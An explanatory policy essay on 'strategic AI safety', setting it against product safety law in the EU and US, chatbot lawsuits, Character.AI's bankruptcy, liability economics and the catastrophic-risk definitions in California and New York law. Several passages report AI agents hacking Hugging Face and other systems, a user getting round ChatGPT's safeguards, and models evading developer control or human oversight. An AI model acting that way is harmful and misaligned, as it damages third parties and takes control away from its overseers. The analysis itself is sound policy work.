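# Strategic AI safety: keeping advanced AI stable, predictable and secure, and how that differs from product safety

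## What does "strategic AI safety" mean, and where does the phrase come from?

Strategic AI safety is the effort to keep the most capable AI systems from harming other countries, whether through failure or deliberate misuse. Daniel Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, defined it as "ensuring that advanced AI remains stable, predictable and secure". Castro is vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, and wrote the op-ed for China Daily, an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese state. The phrase is not an established term. Its only source is this short article, which uses it once, in the last paragraph, and ITIF's summary shortens it to "strategic safety".

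In the article, Castro argues for limited cooperation between the United States and China. He thinks their competition over AI is healthy, but asks which part of AI safety they should still work on together. He defines AI safety in general as ensuring that systems "work as intended and do not create dangerous spillover effects", and sorts failures by whether the damage crosses a border. A self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco does local damage, which each country can deal with through its own regulations and liability law. He puts biased algorithms, privacy problems and deepfakes in domestic politics in the same category. A model that makes it easy to design a biological or chemical weapon, or to automate cyberattacks, endangers people everywhere. Castro calls such dangers "strategic safety issues, not commercial or consumer concerns".

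Each example falls short of a different half of Castro's general definition. The faulty car does not work as intended, while a model that helps a stranger design a pathogen may be working exactly as its developer built it, so the only problem is the spillover. Castro's strategic class covers more than misuse, since he also mentions models that fail in ways that "cascade through digital systems". He also gives the two governments a more commercial reason to care, which is that a major failure on either side would invite a global backlash, and third countries might impose testing requirements that slow both of them down. That could happen without any physical damage crossing a border, so the line between product safety and strategic safety is harder to draw than the car example suggests.

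Castro does not define "stable", "predictable" or "secure", or say how anyone would measure them. He comes closest in his list of topics for joint research, which includes how models behave, how to stop people from modifying a model to get round its safeguards, and how to identify leaked models. The first topic could relate to predictability and the other two to security, but it is less clear what on the list corresponds to stability. The verb "remains" is also odd, because it implies that advanced AI already has all three properties. Less than a year later, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the British government was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems.

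### Advanced AI, externalities, safety and security

"Advanced AI", or frontier AI, usually means the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which are software that carries out complex tasks with little human supervision. Castro sets no threshold for what counts as advanced, and the literature has no agreed one. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for such systems. Some definitions are based on a system's form or how researchers might build it, and others on its effects on society or particular dangerous capabilities. Castro's usage is nearest to the capability-based definitions, because he classes a model as strategic according to what it can help people do. A technical threshold might not have lasted. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed, and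 officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

Castro writes that the strategic risks have "negative externalities that cross borders". A negative externality is a harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. The crossing of borders matters because, when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, that is also an externality, but the pedestrian and the manufacturer are usually subject to the same courts.

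Strategic AI safety covers both accidents, as when an agent deletes a hospital's records while tidying up a server, and misuse, as when a criminal has a model write malware. Engineers have long separated safety from security by whether the harm is intended, and Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply that distinction to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define a system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define it as secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that its secrets stay secret and it keeps working as it should.

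They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and the receiver computes it again to see whether the two match. This catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the message can compute a new checksum for it. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, an autonomous car may drive safely in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hacking. Safety and security also depend on each other, since a hacker who takes over the car can crash it.

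Castro's main example, a model without safety filters that helps design a weapon, fits this scheme awkwardly. Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse as a security problem, but their standard case is an attacker who tricks a language model into bypassing its safety filters. A model without filters will help without being attacked. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which Lin and colleagues discuss, instead places malicious use under safety and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Castro's usage is closer to the report's, since he puts weapons and cyberattacks under safety and makes "secure" one of safety's three parts.

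The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, but they disagreed about what "safety" means. Some wanted it to mean that models function reliably, while others extended it to include deepfakes and biased decisions.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, including in discussions of AI, as the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy pointed out in its commentary *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Castro offered "strategic AI safety" as a shared goal for Washington and Beijing, but a translator could correctly turn the Chinese for that phrase back into English as "strategic AI security". The definition would also become partly circular in Chinese, since the natural word for "secure" is again *anquan*.

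### A property of systems or of relations between states

Each of Castro's adjectives can describe an AI system, or it can describe relations between states that have such systems.

An AI model is stable if it behaves much the same when a user rewords a request, or when a task runs for days instead of minutes. Stability between rival states, which specialists call strategic stability, means that they have little reason to strike first or rush to build up arms. An AI tool for tracking submarines could weaken strategic stability by making one government believe it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single attack.

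A model is predictable if its developer can tell from tests before release how it will behave afterwards. Between states, predictability means that a government can anticipate what its rival will do, for instance that the rival's drones will not open fire without a human order. Security for a model means, among other things, that thieves cannot copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For a country, it means, for example, that the power grid can withstand another country's automated cyberattacks.

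The subject of Castro's sentence is "advanced AI", which suggests that he means properties of AI systems, but his reasons all concern states. He seems to want system-level properties for the sake of state-level results, which those properties may not reliably produce. Suppose an intelligence agency has a model that finds and exploits software flaws, behaves the same way every time, and runs on servers that nobody can break into. That system would be stable, predictable and secure, but it would leave every rival of the agency worse off.

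### Earlier attempts to join safety and strategy

Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania had run into this problem years before, in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief from around the end of 2019 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief covered military AI in the United States, China and Russia. Imbrie and Kania feared that armed forces would rush to field unsafe or untested systems to gain an edge. Once in use, these systems might fail in unforeseen ways or interact unpredictably with an opponent's systems, which could lead to inadvertent escalation, where a conflict grows although neither side wants it to. As an example of military enthusiasm, they cited Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone with autonomous navigation that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027.

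Imbrie and Kania proposed cooperative measures to correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more transparent, and guard against escalation. They acknowledged that working with a rival on AI safety can reduce the risk of accidents and miscalculation, but may also make the rival's machine learning more reliable, allowing it to deploy military systems sooner and use them better. Which effect is larger depends on how much worries about reliability are holding each military back, a question they left to later research. Castro's article does not mention this trade-off. Its examples are general-purpose models rather than weapons systems, but a more reliable general-purpose model can also be useful to a military.

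Philip Zelikow, who led an influential report on the pandemic response, drew the boundaries differently. In an interview with Jonathan Movroydis for the Hoover Institution, he divided the national-security agenda for AI into three groups:

- military uses of AI, such as target acquisition, and the rules for autonomous systems;
- checks on the safety of private AI products, which become a national-security matter once the risk is catastrophic, for example a model that could enable something that kills thousands of people;
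- the study of what "the worst people in the world" could do with frontier AI, including hostile states that train their own models on data no company has.

The interview followed a longer paper, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024). The paper observed that people now commonly equated "AI safety" with checking private firms' products, and it proposed an intelligence and defence agenda that "goes far beyond that". It distinguished assessing a product from assessing a threat to the country, though the two overlap because they involve the same companies and much the same tests. It also said governments should evaluate the danger that people lose control of a highly capable model whose goals differ from theirs, but it took no position on how near that danger was.

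Zelikow and Castro both separate ordinary product checks from more serious risks, Zelikow by scale and Castro by geography. Zelikow would treat a commercial model that caused thousands of deaths inside one country as a national security matter, but on a literal reading of Castro it would be a domestic problem. Conversely, an automated fraud that took small sums from people in forty countries would cross many borders without threatening any nation's security. Castro's article has no counterpart to Zelikow's category of hostile states with their own models, and it asks for China's help, while Zelikow lists China among the adversaries to study.

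### The renaming of the British and American institutes

The British and American governments had both dropped "safety" from the names of the bodies that test AI models for them by the time Castro used the phrase "strategic AI safety".

Britain went first, renaming its AI Safety Institute, which it had set up in November 2023, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office. But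 Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

The Center for AI Policy objected that the new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government had to consider that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. This answers part of the objection, because it kept accidents in scope, at least on paper. The clearest exclusion was bias and free speech. Kyle and Castro agree on bias but disagree about fraud and abuse images, which Kyle still counted as security risks even though the perpetrators and victims may be in one country.

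The British body has kept its new name, the AI Security Institute, though its website still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". It tests leading models before their release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities that way, but it has no legal power to make companies hand models over and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In October 2026 the Cabinet Office reported that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, and that the government was working with it and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government was also considering whether new cyber legislation should deal with autonomous systems that evade human oversight. Critics of the renaming had feared that Britain would neglect harms of this kind, which have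 no perpetrator.

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but for a different reason. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name, but much of the work it assigned to CAISI is what Castro would call strategic. CAISI was to reach voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and examine foreign systems for backdoors. The same office was also to promote the industry by representing American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

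The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists its tasks on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The list is almost word for word the same as that of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

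The centre's position has changed more than its tasks. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's connection to the White House had become direct, and that centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) similarly cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials across. The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on how safely AI systems performed were no longer public. However, by early December NIST had posted the centre's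 recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do.

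## How does product safety deal with AI, and what does it leave out?

Castro leaves faulty self-driving cars to each country's regulators and courts. They rely on product safety, which developed around physical goods and covers the law, standards and engineering that protect users and bystanders from defects in a particular product.

### How product safety works

A kettle manufacturer starts from the intended use, boiling water, and then considers how people will predictably misuse the kettle, for example by switching it on empty. Lawyers and engineers call this foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer has to design for it, usually with an automatic cut-off, or at least warn about it. Standards bodies specify what a kettle must withstand, and a laboratory may certify that a particular model passes. If kettles catch fire anyway, the manufacturer or a regulator recalls them.

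Once a kettle has injured someone, liability law determines who pays. The injured person has to show that the kettle had a defect (a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or a missing warning), that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under strict liability, they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Most manufacturers insure themselves against such claims, and insurers will want to know how they make their kettles before setting a premium.

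Insurance and certification can reinforce each other. In the 1890s a private American testing body, Underwriters Laboratories, certified products for safety, and its certificates became close to compulsory once building codes, insurers and retailers required them. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, uses this example to show what AI lacks in the United States. The federal government has chosen not to regulate AI, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 only asked some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. American product safety for AI therefore depends heavily on lawsuits. The European Union, by contrast, has changed both its liability law and its rules on what companies may sell.

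### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small firms, compares an app maker's new position to that of a kettle manufacturer. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 brought that date forward by one day, so the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives a slightly later one. Governments still have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria had no government bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky.

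Under the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), a chatbot that runs in the cloud is a product, just like a program on a disc, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The recitals, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces, exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book.

If an AI agent that runs a family's heating turns it off on a freezing night and a grandmother ends up in hospital, she has to prove the same things to win compensation as she would for a faulty kettle: that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court will look at foreseeable use, cybersecurity, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

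The claimant cannot inspect the software, so the European Union directive eases her burden of proof. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that they are likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence may matter a good deal for systems that their own developers cannot fully explain. However, the company cannot avoid liability through its terms of service or by blaming a faulty update that was within its control.

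Only natural persons can claim under the directive, however, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. If a faulty agent wiped the servers of every bank and hospital in a country, injured patients would have a claim, but the banks and hospitals would have to rely on contracts or other national law. Much of the cost of the failures Castro describes, which "cascade through digital systems", would fall on organisations like these.

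In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, then withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the parties that support Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, split over AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability act, but Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

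### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is based on the method of European rules for goods such as toys and lifts. An AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. The provider must assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, test the system, document it and make human oversight possible. For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance. The provider then attaches the CE mark, which also appears on electrical goods, monitors the system's performance after sale, reports serious incidents, and withdraws or recalls the system if necessary.

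Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Authorities did begin enforcing the Act that day, along with new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But the technical standards for how companies should comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products. The resulting package, which Kokalari steered through Parliament, has since delayed a core part of the Act, as Stanciuc notes.

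The delay also slightly weakens the new liability law. Under that law, courts presume a product is defective when a claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but only if the rule is already in force.

Whether the EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk depends on what the provider intends the system to do. This works for software that sorts job applications, but it fits general-purpose models badly, because the same model can sort applications and search for flaws in a water company's network. The Act has separate rules for such models.

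### Chatbots as products in American courts

American courts have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product, and the leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations.

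This distinction is close to the EU's line between software and information, and it is hard to apply to a chatbot. Harm to the user usually comes from the text, which the model produced because of its design. No jury will test the distinction in Garcia's case, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four others.

The central issue in *Raine v. OpenAI* is foreseeable misuse. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards. A kettle manufacturer would struggle to make a similar argument about someone switching on an empty kettle, because that misuse is foreseeable. If a company can predict that distressed teenagers will try to talk a chatbot out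 of its safeguards, then banning this in the terms of use is a weak defence, though a jury might still find the safeguards reasonable.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, an American legal advocacy group, announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's case shows both what lawsuits can achieve and their limits. After the families sued, the company added pop-ups that direct users to mental-health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. Senators were also putting pressure on the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause, but this is roughly how liability is supposed to work.

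Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company had been valued at $1 billion in 2023, and now reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent. Its debts were over $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

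The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, obtained by the news site 404 Media. The company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. In a court filing, the company named its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

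Character.ai asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms gets the platform without the lawsuits, and injured families have to seek compensation from the proceeds of the sale, alongside the company's other creditors. The auction in early December raised a little over $52 million, with more than $32 million from a firm called Smirks and Pangs for the platform and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence to the company's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The court will consider the sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

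Fifty-two million dollars might cover a handful of wrongful-death claims, if other creditors did not take most of it. It would cover little of what the company owed if its product had injured a few thousand people. Under the EU directive, governments may compensate the victims of insolvent manufacturers through a national scheme, "preferably not funded by public revenue", but they are not required to have one.

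### When the harm is larger than the firm

The problem gets much worse with catastrophes. As an illustration, take an AI company whose model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected cost to society is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. But if the company has only $5 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. In general, a firm with assets *A* that has a probability *p* of causing harm *H* faces an expected liability of

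*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

and not *p* × *H*. In this example the company feels one-twentieth of the risk it creates.

Now suppose that a year of extra testing would cost the company $200 million and halve the risk. That reduction would be worth $500 million to society but only $25 million to the company, so a company that cares only about profit will skip the testing. It will reject any way of halving the risk that costs more than $25 million, even though society would benefit overall from any that costs less than $500 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it can arise even when no one is reckless or badly informed.

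These figures may overstate expected liability because they assume that the victims always win. If they could prove their case only one time in five, the expected liability would drop to $10 million. A company's assets may also be worth much less after a disaster, when customers leave and nobody wants to buy the model that caused it. On the other hand, the largest developers belong to companies worth far more than $5 billion. A company with $500 billion could pay for all of the harm in this example, but if the harm were $10 trillion, it could again pay for only one-twentieth.

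A failing company has even less to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest when the company is most tempted to cut costs.

### Harms that liability barely reaches

Even a very rich company pays only if somebody can bring a claim against it. Some foreigners can sue an AI developer in its home state over harm to a user. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* concerns a Canadian mother who sued in California. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese national also sued there, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

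Victims have a harder time getting compensation when a disaster happens abroad. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, victims sued Union Carbide, the American parent of the plant's owner, in the United States. A New York judge sent the litigation back to India, where it was settled for $470 million. The EU's product liability directive helps European victims by making the importer or the manufacturer's European representative liable as well, but only if somebody supplied the product in Europe. If a hacker uses a model that is available only in America to attack a clinic in Lyon, the patients have no claim under the directive.

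Companies also use models internally, sometimes for months before they sell them. European rules cover some of this use. Under the European Union directive, a firm that develops a product for its own use can count as a "manufacturer", and the rules apply once the product is first used commercially in the Union. They therefore cover a Paris bank that builds an agent for itself. They probably do not cover a developer that runs an unreleased model in California, and it is unclear whether a test run would count as commercial use even in Paris. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. In the United States, an outsider could sue for negligence but would have to prove that the company was careless, even though its experiments are secret.

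Recent incidents have drawn attention to harm that AI causes before commercial deployment. In the summer of 2026, as Stanciuc reported, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing dispute over who should answer for harm before deployment.

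Deliberate misuse puts another person between the company and the victim. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. EU law is somewhat tougher on manufacturers, because one whose defective product contributed to the damage cannot reduce its liability by pointing to a third party's act. But the claimant still has to prove the defect, which would be easier if the model's safeguards failed the first time a request was reworded than if a skilled attacker spent weeks breaking them.

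Governments are the hardest defendants to hold liable. The AI Act exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and states have broad immunity in each other's courts. A man in Maryland sued Ethiopia's government, saying it had infected his computer with spyware. In 2017 an American appeals court threw out the suit because part of the alleged wrong had taken place outside the United States. A suit over an AI-driven attack by a foreign intelligence agency would probably meet the same obstacle.

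### Safety for customers and safety for outsiders

Competition sometimes makes products safer without help from the courts. Parents pay more for a safe pushchair, and car companies advertise their crash-test results. Businesses likewise have good reason to avoid an AI agent that deletes their files. If advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers, the market would deal with a fair part of the problem.

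Customer demand would not solve every product safety problem, because customers can undervalue even their own safety. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, about 2% of buyers took them. For decades after seat belts became mandatory, many Americans did not wear them. Some of Character.AI's users were children, who were too young to judge the product.

Developers have no financial incentive to protect outsiders. Nobody pays extra for a chatbot because it would refuse to help a stranger make a pathogen, and a customer whose innocent microbiology question is also refused may well switch to a rival. Competition between developers adds to the pressure, but a monopolist would have the same reason to neglect people who don't buy its product and can't sue it.

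Some safety work protects both customers and third parties. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell and less likely to damage someone else's computers. Product safety therefore has to supply the protection that companies wouldn't provide just to improve sales. Liability supplies much of this for local accidents by making the company pay for the harm, but the company would pay for hardly any of the harm from a catastrophe abroad.

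### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Some legal scholars think liability could be extended to cover catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development, as American courts already do to blasting with explosives. He would also allow punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a company caused a smaller harm but had risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. Developers would also have to carry insurance.

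Punitive damages are meant to charge the company for the catastrophe before it happens. In the illustration above, the company ignores the $95 billion of harm that exceeds its assets. At a 1% chance, that is an expected cost of $950 million. Suppose that the same flaw also has a 50% chance of causing a minor accident with $20 million of damage. If the court in the minor case adds $1.9 billion in punitive damages, the company should expect to pay half of that, or $950 million. Together with its original $50 million, it now faces the full $1 billion, which makes the extra testing well worth its cost.

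This works only if minor accidents are common enough and resemble the major one. If the chance of a minor accident were 10%, the award would have to be $9.5 billion, nearly twice what the company owns. If a flaw causes no minor accident before the catastrophe, there is no earlier case in which a court could award damages. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and experts disagree enormously about that probability. The award of $1.9 billion is also 95 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional. The Supreme Court has let courts consider the harm that could have resulted, which leaves some room for larger awards, but Weil's approach might well need new legislation.

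Compulsory insurance can influence a developer before any accident happens. If the company must hold cover for the $95 billion it could not pay itself, a fair premium is about $950 million a year (treating the 1% as an annual risk). If an insurer halved the premium in return for the extra testing, the testing would be worthwhile for the company. The insurer could also send inspectors and refuse to cover a reckless developer, much as insurers once gave force to Underwriters Laboratories' certificates. The case for compulsory insurance is strong for ordinary harms. Even a policy of a few hundred million dollars would have left Character.AI's claimants far less dependent on the auction.

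Insurers struggle to cover the largest harms from AI. They make money by pooling losses that happen separately, like house fires, but a flaw in a widely used model could hit all their customers in the same week. They also have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Nuclear power posed similar difficulties, and governments created special liability rules for it. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and the law caps their liability at the combined total of about $16 billion. The EU's product liability directive likewise excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions cover. A similar scheme for AI would give developers a reason to prevent harm up to the cap, but very little reason to prevent harm beyond it unless regulators added other incentives.

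The directive bars European governments from making product liability stricter, but it lets them create separate liability that does not depend on a defect. A country could therefore make developers strictly liable for dangerous AI and require them to insure against it. Such a law would bind companies with assets or customers in that country, but it would do little about a criminal who runs a stolen copy of a model and nothing about a foreign intelligence agency.

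## Which AI harms count as strategic?

Castro counts an AI harm as strategic if it crosses a border, beyond the reach of one country's regulators and courts. This test includes some harms that no defence ministry would worry about and misses others that would alarm any of them. California, New York, the European Union and the White House have each defined the most serious AI risks, and none of their definitions depends on whether a harm crosses a border.

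### Problems with the border test

It isn't obvious what has to cross a border for a harm to count as strategic. When infected people carry a virus abroad, the damage itself spreads. In a foreign disinformation campaign, the damage stays in one country and only the culprits are abroad. A faulty product crosses a border because somebody exported it.

Harm from an exported product can cross borders without being strategic. A driver-assistance app sold in sixty countries might fail to detect cyclists at dusk. The injuries would be the kind of cross-border negative externality Castro describes, but each country could ban the app from its roads, and many of the victims could sue under product liability law. Similarly, airbags made by the Japanese company Takata could explode, and they killed more than 30 people, most of them in the United States. Carmakers recalled about 100 million inflators,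 but no government treated the defect as a threat from Japan.

A harm can also be strategic without crossing a border. In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an operating error at the Hsinta power station cut off electricity to about 5.5 million households in Taiwan. Taiwan's grid isn't connected to any other, so the blackout stayed on the island. If an AI agent balancing the grid had made the error, the blackout would have counted as a domestic problem under Castro's test, like a car crash in San Francisco. But Taiwan's government would have had to rule out an attack before it could treat the failure as an accident, and military planners in Beijing would have learned how much of the island a single fault can black out. Similarly, if a faulty fraud filter blocked every electronic payment in a country for a week, nearly all the losses would be domestic, but the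 government might struggle to pay its soldiers.

In an older case, unrelated to AI, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, all inside the Soviet Union. The American government suspected that Moscow was breaking the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, and the two countries argued about it until Boris Yeltsin admitted the cause in 1992.

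It seems simpler to ask whether a harm changes how another state sees its own security than to extend the border test to include suspicion and alarm. The extended test would cover Taiwan and Sverdlovsk, but also recessions, coups and bad harvests, since these worry the neighbours too. However, governments can answer the security question in whatever way suits them. In 2018, for example, the United States cited national security to justify tariffs on Canadian steel. So it also helps to ask how large the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it, since outsiders can check those answers more easily.

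### California and New York count deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its central term is "catastrophic risk". Under the definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an archive of AI laws, a harm has to meet three conditions:

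- a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss;
- the harm must arise from a "single incident";
- in that incident the model must have given "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted "with no meaningful human oversight" in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.

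A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), including any later fine-tuning. Its developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

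New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators amended it to bring it closer to California's law, and the two now share the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amended text, from the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

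The threshold of 50 people seems to have come more from bargaining than from theory. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's law also started with a threshold of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Sixty deaths in Fresno would meet the numerical part of California's definition, while twenty deaths across four countries would not. The law therefore covers domestic disasters, such as a grid failure, better than the border test does. But it has serious strategic gaps. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that costs $5 billion, the attack probably falls outside the definition, because humans were supervising. The clause on weapons has no such exception. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical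 safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its best model. (The law's whistleblower section, which FindLaw reprints, also covers thefts that lead to property loss.) "Lawful activity of the federal government" never counts as a catastrophic risk, even if it harms other countries.

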